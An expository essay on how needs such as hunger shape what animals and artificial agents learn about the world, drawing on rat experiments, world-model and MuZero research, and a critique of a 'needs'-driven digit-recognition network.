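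A change in bodily need can also change how an animal uses what it already knows. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies react as though they were dangerously short of salt, a state they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in this new state. They had already learned that the lever predicted salt, and the need changed only the salt's value to them.

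Both experiments suggest that needs mainly direct the use of a model, but reward also affects which details the brain represents. In 2006, Daniel Polley, Elizabeth Steinberg and Michael Merzenich trained two groups of rats on the same set of tones, which varied in pitch and loudness. One group earned food by recognising a particular pitch, the other by recognising a particular loudness. In each group, the part of the brain that processes sound reorganised around the feature that earned food and not around the other. Since both groups heard the same kinds of tones, the difference must have come from which feature earned food.

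Something similar happens in artificial agents. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to compress the frames of a game without using the score. They noted that in a driving game it failed to reproduce some road tiles that mattered for driving, while in another game it reproduced the pattern of bricks on the walls in detail. They suggested that also learning to predict rewards might help the network capture what mattered for the task, but warned that this might make it less useful for new tasks. MuZero is an extreme case of fitting a model to its task, because it predicts only what planning requires.

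The title of *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) suggests more direct evidence. The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. At regular intervals, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the network's learning rate, which sets how much each example changes its weights, by a fixed step, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowered it. The program tried both options on recent images and chose the one that gave better accuracy. Meanwhile, the researchers kept swapping the labels of two digits, so that zeros might suddenly count as nines.

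An ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the network with "needs" when the labels stayed the same. But when two labels were swapped every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the network with "needs" kept improving.

This is weak evidence that needs were responsible. A network whose labels keep changing should learn quickly, and the program found a higher learning rate by testing which rate worked. Man and colleagues compared it only with fixed and randomly changing rates, not with standard methods of adjusting the rate, which don't involve needs. In their published pseudocode, the change in rate also depends on the label the network assigns, even when that label is wrong, so mistaking a 2 for a 7 never has an unexpected effect. The experiment also concerns only how fast a network learns, not whether it forms a better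 model of anything.

Needs can even lead to a poorer model. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, in *Neural representation in active inference*, distinguish models that only predict the outcomes of an organism's actions from models that reconstruct its surroundings, and suggest that different organisms may use different kinds. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll famously described a tick that waits on a plant, drops when it smells a substance from the skin of mammals, and looks for a warm place to bite. The tick's need is urgent, but it has hardly any model of the woods. Conversely, in the mathematical framework of *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent without preferences comes to fit the actual causes of what it senses, while an agent with preferences also comes to fit what it values.

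This agrees with Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent able to achieve many different goals must contain a transition model. A single need that the animal can always meet in the same way requires much less of a model. People have many needs and meet them in changing circumstances and with the help of others, which may be why they had to learn so much about the world.

Needs such as hunger partly determine what people write about, and therefore what a language model learns from their writing. Books about mushrooms describe the differences between edible and deadly species at length because people who confused them died. A model trained on those books can learn the differences without needing to eat, but it can't examine a species that nobody has described.
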